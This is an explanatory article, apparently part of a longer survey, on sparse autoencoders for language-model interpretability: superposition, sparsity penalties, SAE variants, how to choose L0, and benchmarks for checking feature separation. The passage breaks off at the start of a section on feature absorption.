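# Training sparse autoencoders jointly with a language model

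## Hidden states, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to read the internal state of a language model. It takes the long list of numbers that the model holds at some point in its computation and rewrites it as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as "this is Arabic" or "this is a scientific citation". They normally finish training the language model, freeze it, and then fit the SAE to the model's internal states. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

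A smaller line of work trains the language model jointly with the SAE to make the model's internal states easier to decompose into features. It is an open question whether a model trained this way has better-separated features than an ordinary model with an SAE fitted afterwards.

### What a language model holds for each token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state,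 or activation vector.

After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss, called next-token cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for a probability of one. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss, which includes no term for whether a person can read the hidden states.

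### Three features in two dimensions

The obvious way to interpret a hidden state is to examine each entry separately. This makes most sense inside the MLP, where each entry, called a neuron, passes separately through a nonlinear function. Some neurons track a single property of the input, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers usually call such a neuron polysemantic.

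The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, and the explanation assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden states. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use overlapping directions to store more features than their hidden states have dimensions.

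Two dimensions are enough to show how this can work. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose that a model needs three features and sets their directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of the hidden state with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the hidden state is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two wrong readings are interference. A ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, removes this interference and leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

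Features interfere when they are active together. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the hidden state is (0, 0), the same as if no feature were present. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse. If each feature is active independently on 1% of tokens, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of tokens, compared with 50% of tokens if each feature is active half the time.

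The same picture explains the confusing neurons, because neither coordinate corresponds to a single feature. The first coordinate is 1 when feature 1 is active and −0.5 when feature 2 or feature 3 is active, and the second responds to both feature 2 and feature 3.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. One network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

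Their analysis of the loss explains why. Representing one more feature lowers the error on that feature but raises the error on features whose directions overlap with its own. In a linear network the added error always outweighs the reduction, so the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active, as in the triangle above. Real hidden states also have room for far more features than a plane does, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

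All this evidence comes from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Finding polysemantic neurons in a real network does not show that it uses superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network can keep its features perpendicular and still have polysemantic neurons if the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. They therefore define superposition in terms of the feature directions, which must overlap while still letting a single decoder recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

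### The sparse autoencoder, with one vector passed through it

If a hidden state is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one would like to recover the stock of directions and the amount of each in a given hidden state. An SAE attempts both with two matrices. Write x for a hidden state with n entries. The SAE computes

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has m rows, one for each latent, and the output z holds the m latent values. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is a direction of length one in the space of hidden states, and the columns form the dictionary. The vectors b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the rebuilt hidden state. Since m is larger than n, often many times larger, the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the space has dimensions. Training lowers the reconstruction error, which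 is the squared distance between x and x̂, while a second term in the loss (classically an L1 penalty on the latent values) keeps most latents at zero.

If the triangle's three directions serve as both the dictionary and the rows of E, and both offsets are zero, then the hidden state x = (2, 0.4) gives encoder dot products of 2, −0.65 and −1.35. After the ReLU, the latents are z = (2, 0, 0), with only the first active. The decoder returns twice the first direction, x̂ = (2, 0), and the reconstruction error is 0.4², or 0.16.

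The SAE has replaced the hidden state with a simple description, "feature 1 at strength 2", and dropped the 0.4. The 0.4 may have been noise, or it may have come from a fourth feature that the dictionary has no direction for. The SAE's output doesn't show which.

Bricken and colleagues found that the encoder rows of a trained SAE, unlike those of this hand-made one, do not simply copy the dictionary directions. Where several latents have similar directions, training tilts their encoder rows further apart, which reduces false firing between neighbours. They also argue for a simple encoder, a single matrix followed by a ReLU. Finding the sparsest combination of directions exactly is NP-hard, and a stronger algorithm might recover features from the hidden states that the language model itself cannot read. An encoder about as powerful as one MLP layer is less likely to do this.

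### Fitting an SAE to a finished model

A post-hoc SAE is trained on the hidden states of a finished, frozen model. Bricken and colleagues used a typical procedure. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens. They then ran the model over 40 million passages of text, recorded the MLP activations at 250 tokens from each passage, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that every batch mixed many contexts. They trained the SAE on just over 8 billion of these vectors, in batches of 8,192. At intervals, they restarted latents that had stopped firing, using inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They repeated this process with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and examined one with 4,096 in detail.

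The language model stayed fixed throughout. This is the main practical advantage of a post-hoc SAE, because it cannot damage the model under study. It is also a limitation, which Elhage and colleagues pointed out a year before the SAE results appeared. An SAE fitted after training has to accept whatever superposition training has "baked in". If training itself includes pressure towards separate features, the model can change in response.

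They sketched two ways of applying such pressure: build models without superposition, or only reduce it so that the models are easier to decompose later. They expected the first to take a lot of resources, because language models store information about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens, and superposition stores such rare features with the least interference.

### Four ways to combine an SAE with a model

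Later work has produced four set-ups. They differ in which weights are trained and in what the rest of the model receives during training.

| Set-up | What the training changes | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on a frozen model (post-hoc) | The SAE | The original hidden state |
| SAE and model trained together | Both at once | The original hidden state; the SAE contributes a loss term |
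| Model adapted to a frozen SAE | The model | The SAE's reconstruction |
| Sparse bottleneck built into the model | The model, bottleneck included | Only what the few active latents rebuild |

Joint training is the general name for set-ups in which the model's own weights change in response to a sparse code, which includes every set-up except the post-hoc SAE. The blog post *sae regularization produces more interpretable models* trains an SAE and a model together by adding the SAE's losses to the ordinary cross-entropy. The SAE can be discarded after training and the altered model kept. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the bottleneck into the transformer, with a sparse layer in front of every MLP, and the MLP works only with the latents that layer keeps.

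These differences affect how to interpret a good result. An added loss term only encourages the model to produce hidden states that the SAE can reconstruct well. The model can still carry information in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and later layers can use it. A bottleneck blocks this information at the point where it is placed.

### Why train them together at all

The main motive for joint training is that a concept's absence from a post-hoc SAE is ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features would one day support claims such as "this model has no machinery for deliberate deception". But if someone searches a post-hoc dictionary for a latent that tracks deception and finds none, they can't tell from the dictionary whether the model has a separate direction for deception that the SAE missed, or only ever represented deception mixed with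 other concepts.

SAEs miss some of what hidden states contain. Bricken and colleagues kept finding more latents, and rarer ones, as they enlarged their dictionaries, which suggests that they had not found all the features of even a one-layer model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the hidden state it came from. They use this to explain why, on 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers trained on the latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's hidden states.

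A direct classifier of this kind can resolve part of the ambiguity. If it detects the concept in the hidden states and no latent does, the SAE has missed it. But the researcher must know which concept to look for, and a successful classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model gives the concept a separate direction or uses it.

A post-hoc SAE may also learn latents that the model doesn't use. Mack and colleagues ask whether the latents correspond to anything in the model's computation, or whether they reflect the training text and the tendencies of the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues also fitted an SAE to a transformer with randomised weights, which had learned nothing. Under automated scoring, its latents were more interpretable at the median than those of the real model, though many of them fired on only one particular token. Human graders preferred the real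 model's latents, so the comparison casts doubt on automated scores as much as on SAEs, but it shows that readable latents can come from the text alone.

A sparse bottleneck addresses this worry more directly than any post-hoc method can. If the next block receives only the active latents, it must compute with them, and a concept that has no effect on them cannot affect that block. However, this does not make each latent correspond to one feature, and Bricken and colleagues argue that training may work against such a correspondence.

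Towards Monosemanticity reports that its team tried sparse activations before turning to SAEs, and even trained models in which only one neuron fired at a time. That rules out superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, the paper considers a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature alone, the model is certain a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, so the average cross-entropy is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

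The example depends on having too few neurons, since four such neurons could represent one feature each and bring the loss to zero. But Bricken and colleagues expected the preference to hold generally for models trained on cross-entropy, and gave up on sparse architectures for that reason. They did not think it applied as strongly to squared reconstruction error, the loss they used to train their SAEs. If they are right, a bottleneck trained on cross-entropy alone is the joint set-up most susceptible to this preference, and using a very wide dictionary is the most plausible way to counter it.

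## The trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and what an L1 penalty does

Squared reconstruction error does not make an SAE sparse by itself. An SAE with enough active latents can rebuild almost any hidden state, but a description with thousands of active entries is no easier to read than the hidden state was. The training loss therefore has to charge for active latents as well as for errors. The classic loss, which Bricken and colleagues used, is

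loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. Since a ReLU never outputs a negative number, the penalty is λ times the sum of the latent values. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger λ gives fewer active latents and a larger reconstruction error.

Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active per token, but they can't minimise it directly by gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss. A latent counts as one active latent whether its value is 0.5 or 0.499. The count jumps when the latent reaches zero and has zero slope everywhere else, so it gives no direction in which to move the weights. The L1 penalty is used instead because it has the same slope, λ, at every positive value, and so pushes each active latent steadily towards zero. The drawback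 is that the penalty is five times as large for a latent at 5 as for a latent at 1, although each counts as one active latent.

### Shrinkage in a single latent

Take an SAE with one latent, whose direction has length one, and a hidden state that is x times that direction. The best latent value a is the one that minimises (x − a)² + λa. The slope of this expression is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. When x is smaller than λ/2 this would be negative, and the best value the ReLU allows is zero. So

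a = max(x − λ/2, 0)

With λ = 0.2, inputs of 1.0, 0.15 and 0.08 become 0.9, 0.05 and 0. The penalty is meant to remove inputs like the 0.08, which is so weak that it may well be interference. But it also reduces the other two by 0.1 each, which is a tenth of the 1.0 and two thirds of the 0.15. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, and statisticians have long known it from the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty.

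Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same result for a feature that is either on or off. The feature's frequency does not affect the result, because a latent that stays at zero adds nothing to the loss. They then looked for shrinkage in SAEs with 2,048 latents trained on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84 to 89% as long as the original hidden states.

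To find out how much of this they could repair, they froze the encoder so that the same latents fired as before, gave each latent a scaling factor, and retrained these factors and the decoder without the penalty. This reduced the reconstruction error by about 9% and the SAE's damage to the language model's predictions, measured in perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy), by 24%. Training the scaling factors alone reduced the error by 6% and the damage by 16%. Weak latents needed more scaling up than strong ones, as the derivation predicts. Frequent latents also needed more than rare ones, which the derivation does not predict, so the one-latent calculation only partly explains what happens in a full dictionary.

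A reconstruction can be shorter than the hidden state even without shrinkage from the L1 penalty. If it points in slightly the wrong direction, making it shorter brings it closer to the hidden state. At an angle of 30 degrees, for example, the error is smallest when the reconstruction has 87% of the hidden state's length. This may partly explain why the lengths in those five layers rose only to between 92 and 98% after the repair.

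### Why scale matters

The derivation assumed a direction of length one, and without that restriction the L1 penalty would have little effect. Suppose training halves a latent's encoder weights and doubles the length of its direction in the decoder. The latent fires on the same tokens at half the value, and the reconstruction does not change, but the latent's penalty halves. By repeating this, training could bring the penalty close to zero without making the latents any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every column of the decoder to length one. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe a later alternative that multiplies each latent value by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty. The halving and doubling then cancel, so the decoder's columns can have any length.

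The size of the hidden states matters for a similar reason. If every hidden state in a layer is s times as large, the squared error grows by s² but the penalty only by s:

(sx − sa)² + λsa = s²[(x − a)² + (λ/s)a]

With λ = 0.2, the L1 penalty shrinks an input of 10 by 1%, to 9.9, and an input of 1 by 10%, to 0.9. A layer whose hidden states are ten times as large as another's therefore responds to λ as the other would to λ/10. Using a single λ for the whole model will usually leave more latents active in the layers with larger hidden states.

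Wright and Sharkey used the same coefficient for all six layers of Pythia-70m, and the average number of active latents ranged from 13 in the first layer to 81 in the last. Differences in hidden-state size may not be the only cause, because layers may also differ in how many features they represent. Many researchers remove the effect of size by rescaling the hidden states first. For example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) scaled every hidden state to length one in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. The problem is harder in joint training, because the language model can change the size of its hidden states while λ stays the same.

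### When one latent is cheaper than two

Shrinkage makes latent values too small. The L1 penalty can also change which directions the SAE learns, and this matters more for feature separation.

Suppose a model represents two features in perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are active with strength 1. The hidden state is then (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs it exactly, with both latents at 1. An SAE with a single merged latent, whose direction is (0.71, 0.71), also reconstructs it exactly, with that latent at 1.41. The merged latent gives a lower L1 norm, 1.41 instead of 2, because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides combined.

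Merging causes reconstruction error when one of the features occurs alone. The hidden state is then (1, 0), and the merged latent's best reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5), which it produces at a value of 0.71. The squared error is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5.

| Hidden state | Separate latents: sum of values | Separate latents: error | Merged latent: value | Merged latent: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), both features active | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
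| (1, 0), one feature active | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The table leaves out shrinkage. With shrinkage included and λ = 0.2, the merged latent lowers the total loss by about 0.11 on each token where both features are active and raises it by about 0.44 on each token where only one is. Merging therefore lowers the average loss if the features occur together on more than about 80% of the tokens where either occurs. With λ = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 60%, so a stronger penalty leads to merging features that occur together less often.

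An SAE with spare latents can keep one for each feature and add a third for the combination, which gives it the lower penalty on every token without increasing the error. The third latent then stands for something that the language model may represent only as the sum of two features. When a specific feature always comes with a more general one, the same reduction in penalty leads to feature absorption, in which the general latent stops firing wherever the specific latent represents the general feature too. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduces this with synthetic features that occur together, and finds that it can happen even when they don't always occur together, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

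A penalty on the number of active latents can also reward merging, even though it doesn't cause shrinkage, because merging two active latents into one lowers that number.

### Measuring the trade-off

Researchers judge an SAE's reconstructions in two ways. The simpler way is to measure the reconstruction error, which they usually divide by the error of always predicting the average hidden state. A score of 0 then means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means one no better than predicting the average.

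The reconstruction error weights all directions in the hidden state equally, including any that later layers don't use. The loss increase avoids this by measuring the effect on the language model's predictions. To compute it, one runs the model on some text, runs it again with the hidden states at one layer replaced by the SAE's reconstructions, and subtracts the first run's cross-entropy from the second's. Wright and Sharkey cite an early SAE on the second layer of Pythia-70m that raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so the loss increase was ln(40/25), or about 0.47.

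Many papers convert the loss increase into a percentage called loss recovered, where 0% is the loss when all the hidden states at that layer are set to zero and 100% is the loss of the unmodified model. Setting hidden states to zero does so much damage that a mediocre SAE can score well. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss. However, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted had about the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This compute comparison gives a much better idea of how much the SAE missed.

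Joint training may make the language model itself worse. The loss increase doesn't measure this, because it only compares the jointly trained model with and without the SAE's reconstructions. A fair test must also compare that model's loss with the loss of an ordinary model.

Neither measure means much without L0, since one SAE may have a lower error than another only because it uses more latents. Training several SAEs of the same type with different values of λ gives a series of points, each with its own L0 and error, and the curve through them is the frontier for that type. One type is better than another if its curve shows a lower error at the same L0.

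L0, the number of latents active per token, has a large effect on reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the normalised error of their GPT-4 SAEs from L0 and the number of latents in the dictionary. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents and an L0 of 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42. Doubling L0 to 64 lowers the error to about 0.37, as does making the dictionary four times as large with L0 still at 32. If joint training gives better reconstruction but at twice the L0, the higher L0 may therefore account for all of the improvement.

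### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders

In a ReLU SAE, the encoder's output determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. The L1 penalty helps select which latents are active, but it makes their strengths less accurate.

A flat penalty for each active latent would not have this problem. If the single latent adds λ to the loss whenever it is active, whatever its value, then keeping it at its true value x gives a loss of λ, and switching it off gives a loss of x². The loss is therefore lowest when x is left unchanged above √λ and set to zero otherwise. A penalty of 0.01 puts the cut-off at 0.1, the same as the L1 penalty with λ = 0.2, but the inputs 1.0, 0.15 and 0.08 now become 1.0, 0.15 and 0. In 2024 researchers introduced three types of SAE that work more like this.

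In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues split the encoder into a gate, which determines which latents are active, and a second part, which estimates their strength. The two parts share most of their weights, and the L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Because the gate's yes-or-no output has no useful gradient, an additional loss term trains its raw outputs to reconstruct the hidden state too. This means each training step takes up to 50% more compute, so for a fair comparison they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% larger dictionaries.

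On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. One measure of shrinkage is a ratio that equals 1 when the reconstructions have no bias in size and is lower when they are systematically too small. This ratio stayed close to 1 for Gated SAEs, but for ordinary SAEs it was below 1 and fell further as λ grew.

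TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, drop the L1 penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k. Training minimises only the reconstruction error. At equal L0, TopK SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU SAEs and about the same error as Gated ones, and they increased the language model's loss less than either. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died, meaning they stopped firing altogether. Better initialisation of the encoder and an extra loss that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE.

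Gao and colleagues also tested whether shrinkage explains the whole gap between ReLU and TopK. For each token, they fixed the decoder and the set of active latents, then searched for the latent values that gave the lowest error. In ReLU SAEs, these values were on average higher than the encoder's, as one would expect after shrinkage. TopK SAEs showed no such tendency. But even with the best values, the ReLU SAEs still did worse than the TopK SAEs. The penalty must also have affected which directions the ReLU SAEs learned or which latents they activated, which rescaling can't undo.

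The third type goes back to penalising the count itself. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own threshold. Raw encoder outputs below the threshold become zero, and those above pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained these thresholds with a loss equal to the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. This seems to bring back the problem of the missing slope.

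They avoided this problem by using the average loss over many tokens. Raising a latent's threshold by a small amount changes nothing for almost all tokens. But in a large batch, a few tokens have raw outputs just above the threshold, and the latent becomes inactive on those tokens. The average number of active latents falls a little and the average error usually rises a little, so the average loss has a slope even though the loss for one token has none. They estimated this slope from tokens whose raw outputs lay in a narrow window around the threshold. The sparsity penalty affects only the thresholds, and the SAE's other weights are trained only to reconstruct.

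They compared all three types on Google's Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents in each SAE. At equal L0, the JumpReLU SAEs consistently increased the model's loss less than the Gated ones, and matched or slightly beat the TopK ones. Both the JumpReLU and the TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than the Gated ones. Such latents tended to be harder to interpret, though they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. The researchers call JumpReLU a mild improvement.

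The better frontiers did not come with clearly more interpretable latents. In the Gated SAE study, raters who mostly did not know which type of SAE they were looking at scored each latent 0 (uninterpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a significance test did not rule out that the two types were equally interpretable. Five raters in the JumpReLU study also found little difference between the three newer types.

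More recent methods vary the number of latents per token, because the fixed k of TopK SAEs makes a simple conjunction use as many as a dense technical term. BatchTopK picks the largest latents across a whole batch, so some tokens get more than others. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network to predict how many latents each input needs. Selection is gradual during training so that gradients can pass through it, but Stępień, Mazur and colleagues warn that an SAE can hide information in latents with tiny but non-zero weights, so they finish training with a hard cut-off. The same problem could affect any joint set-up whose bottleneck is only approximately sparse.

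### Error and loss increase can diverge

Results on newer language models show why it helps to report both measures. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. For Qwen3-1.7B, they trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at every layer, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and target L0 values of 80 and 160.

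Averaged over the layers, doubling L0 barely changed the share of variance the SAEs explained, but it generally reduced the loss increase. The additional latents apparently restored information that contributes little to a hidden state's squared length but matters for predicting the next token. There are only two L0 values per dictionary, so these results show the direction of the trade-off better than its shape.

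The loss increase also tended to be larger for SAEs on attention outputs than for those on the residual stream or the MLP output. SAEs at the latter two sites preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next few, and then gradually improved with depth. On attention outputs, the larger dictionary gave less stable results than the smaller one at the same L0. He and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary had split features into less consistent pieces, or that absorption had increased, but they did not test either explanation.

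A good frontier does not prove that an SAE's features are good. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could assign one to every possible hidden state. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, but its dictionary would reveal no structure.

### What a wrong L0 does to features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a right value, and that an SAE with a different L0 learns the wrong features. If so, the points on the frontier are not equally legitimate choices of L0.

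Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first used synthetic data, where they knew the true features. Their smallest experiment had five features with perpendicular directions, two of them active on average. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. A second SAE, started from the correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, the four latents took on a negative part of it. As an example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

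The reason is similar to the one in the merging example. The two features are again perpendicular, but only one latent can be active at a time. If each latent points exactly along one feature, the SAE has to leave out one feature when both are active, and the error is 1. Tilting each latent 10 degrees towards the other lowers this error to 0.66, because the active latent then also reconstructs part of the second feature. When only one feature is active, the tilt raises the error from 0 to just 0.03. With the offsets at zero, the tilt lowers the average error if the features occur together on more than about 8% of the tokens where either occurs. The limit on active latents is enough to cause this, even without an L1 penalty.

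In a larger experiment, with 50 features of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and measured a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE they built by hand from the true features, with the same L0, had an error of 4.88. On a plot of the frontier, the correct dictionary would look much worse than the wrong one. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it wherever training starts.

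Too high an L0 also mixed features, but many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the evidence there is less direct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and used two indicators of the correct L0. One was the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions, which was lowest at the correct L0 in the synthetic experiments. The other was how well simple classifiers performed more than 100 tasks using only a few latents. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the classifiers did best at about the same L0. Many public SAEs, even those for large models,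 have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

The figure of 200 comes from two small models, and for one of them the overlap stayed almost flat over a wide range of higher values, so 200 is not a general rule. Even a single layer may not have one right value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma-2-2b seemed to become cleaner while others mixed more features. JumpReLU SAEs may handle this better because each latent has its own threshold, and in the synthetic experiments their L0 stayed near the correct value over a wide range of λ.

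All these experiments fitted SAEs to fixed data. A jointly trained model could adapt to a low L0 by using fewer features per token, or by using a single direction to represent features that often occur together. In the second case, the SAE's latents would match the model's directions, but those shared directions would still mix features.

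## How to tell whether features have been separated

Features are well separated when each latent corresponds to one feature and each feature to one latent. The frontier measures neither, and very different dictionaries can reach about the same point on it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrated this with synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each hidden state from about 20 of them. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, all with the correct dictionary size and L0. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the hidden state by itself.

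When all features were equally common, every type of SAE except TopK explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE matched 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

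For real models, researchers have to rely on indirect tests. The standard collection is SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used to score more than 200 SAEs of seven types. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had a worse tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but did best on five of the eight measures. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and interpretability scores but made feature absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

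Chanin (2026), a member of the SAEBench team, later audited six of SAEBench's tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He ran each test five times on the same SAE to measure the test's noise, and tracked the scores during SAE training. Where he could, he also compared scores with the truth on synthetic data with 16,384 known features.

### Automated interpretability scores

To score a latent automatically, researchers give a language model passages that activate the latent, and the model writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses this description to predict which passages in a new set activate the latent. In SAEBench, the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

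A high score means that the latent's firing has a short description. The description need not refer to anything that the model learned, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed with the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the ordinary models and on three versions without learned computation:

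- models in which they had replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- models randomised in the same way, except for the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output;
- the models as they were before training began.

As a control, the trained models received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so the same word never had the same input vector twice. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each SAE.

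For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. For instance, one latent from the randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on "trainers", a pattern that is easy to describe and predict.

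Heap and colleagues distinguished the trained models from the randomised ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread increased with depth in the trained models but not in the randomised ones. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that the average score fails to show whether SAEs find more in a trained model, not that they find nothing more.

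The interpretability score is also a weak test of whether features have been separated. If two features nearly always occur together, a latent that merges them can still be described well and so score well. A latent that misses 5% of the tokens it should fire on scores almost as well as one that misses none, because few of the test passages will come from that 5%. In one of Heap and colleagues' comparisons, SAEs with only four active latents and a dictionary only twice the size of the hidden state reconstructed much worse than the standard SAEs but had similar interpretability scores.

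### Sparse probing

Sparse probing uses labelled examples of a concept, such as product reviews marked positive or negative. The researcher finds the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples and trains a linear classifier on those latents alone. If the classifier is accurate with k = 1, a single latent tracks the concept well. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that every SAE scored higher than individual entries of the hidden state, which reached 0.65 under the same procedure. The SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range.

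A large dictionary can raise the score by itself, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with the concept by chance. The test also covers only the labelled examples. A latent that fires on both French text and chess notation would pass a test for French if the examples contained no chess. Chanin notes that the test also does not penalise a latent for firing more often than it should, because the classifier sets its own threshold.

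On his synthetic data, sparse probing scores still correlated fairly well with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. With k = 16, the rank correlation was above 0.8 for tasks that combined two or three features. For single features, however, almost every trained SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99, although the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can thus identify a poor dictionary but has trouble ranking good ones.

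Using more datasets also lets the test detect smaller differences. The original SAEBench version uses five, and with k = 1, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A later version uses 113 datasets and lowers this threshold to 0.004. Chanin considers the later version the most reliable of the tests he audited.

### Feature absorption: pigs and mammals

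Sparse probing can give a high score to a latent that fails on a small, specific part of its concept. The absorption test checks for these failures, which arise when one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" in an example from Karvonen and colleagues.

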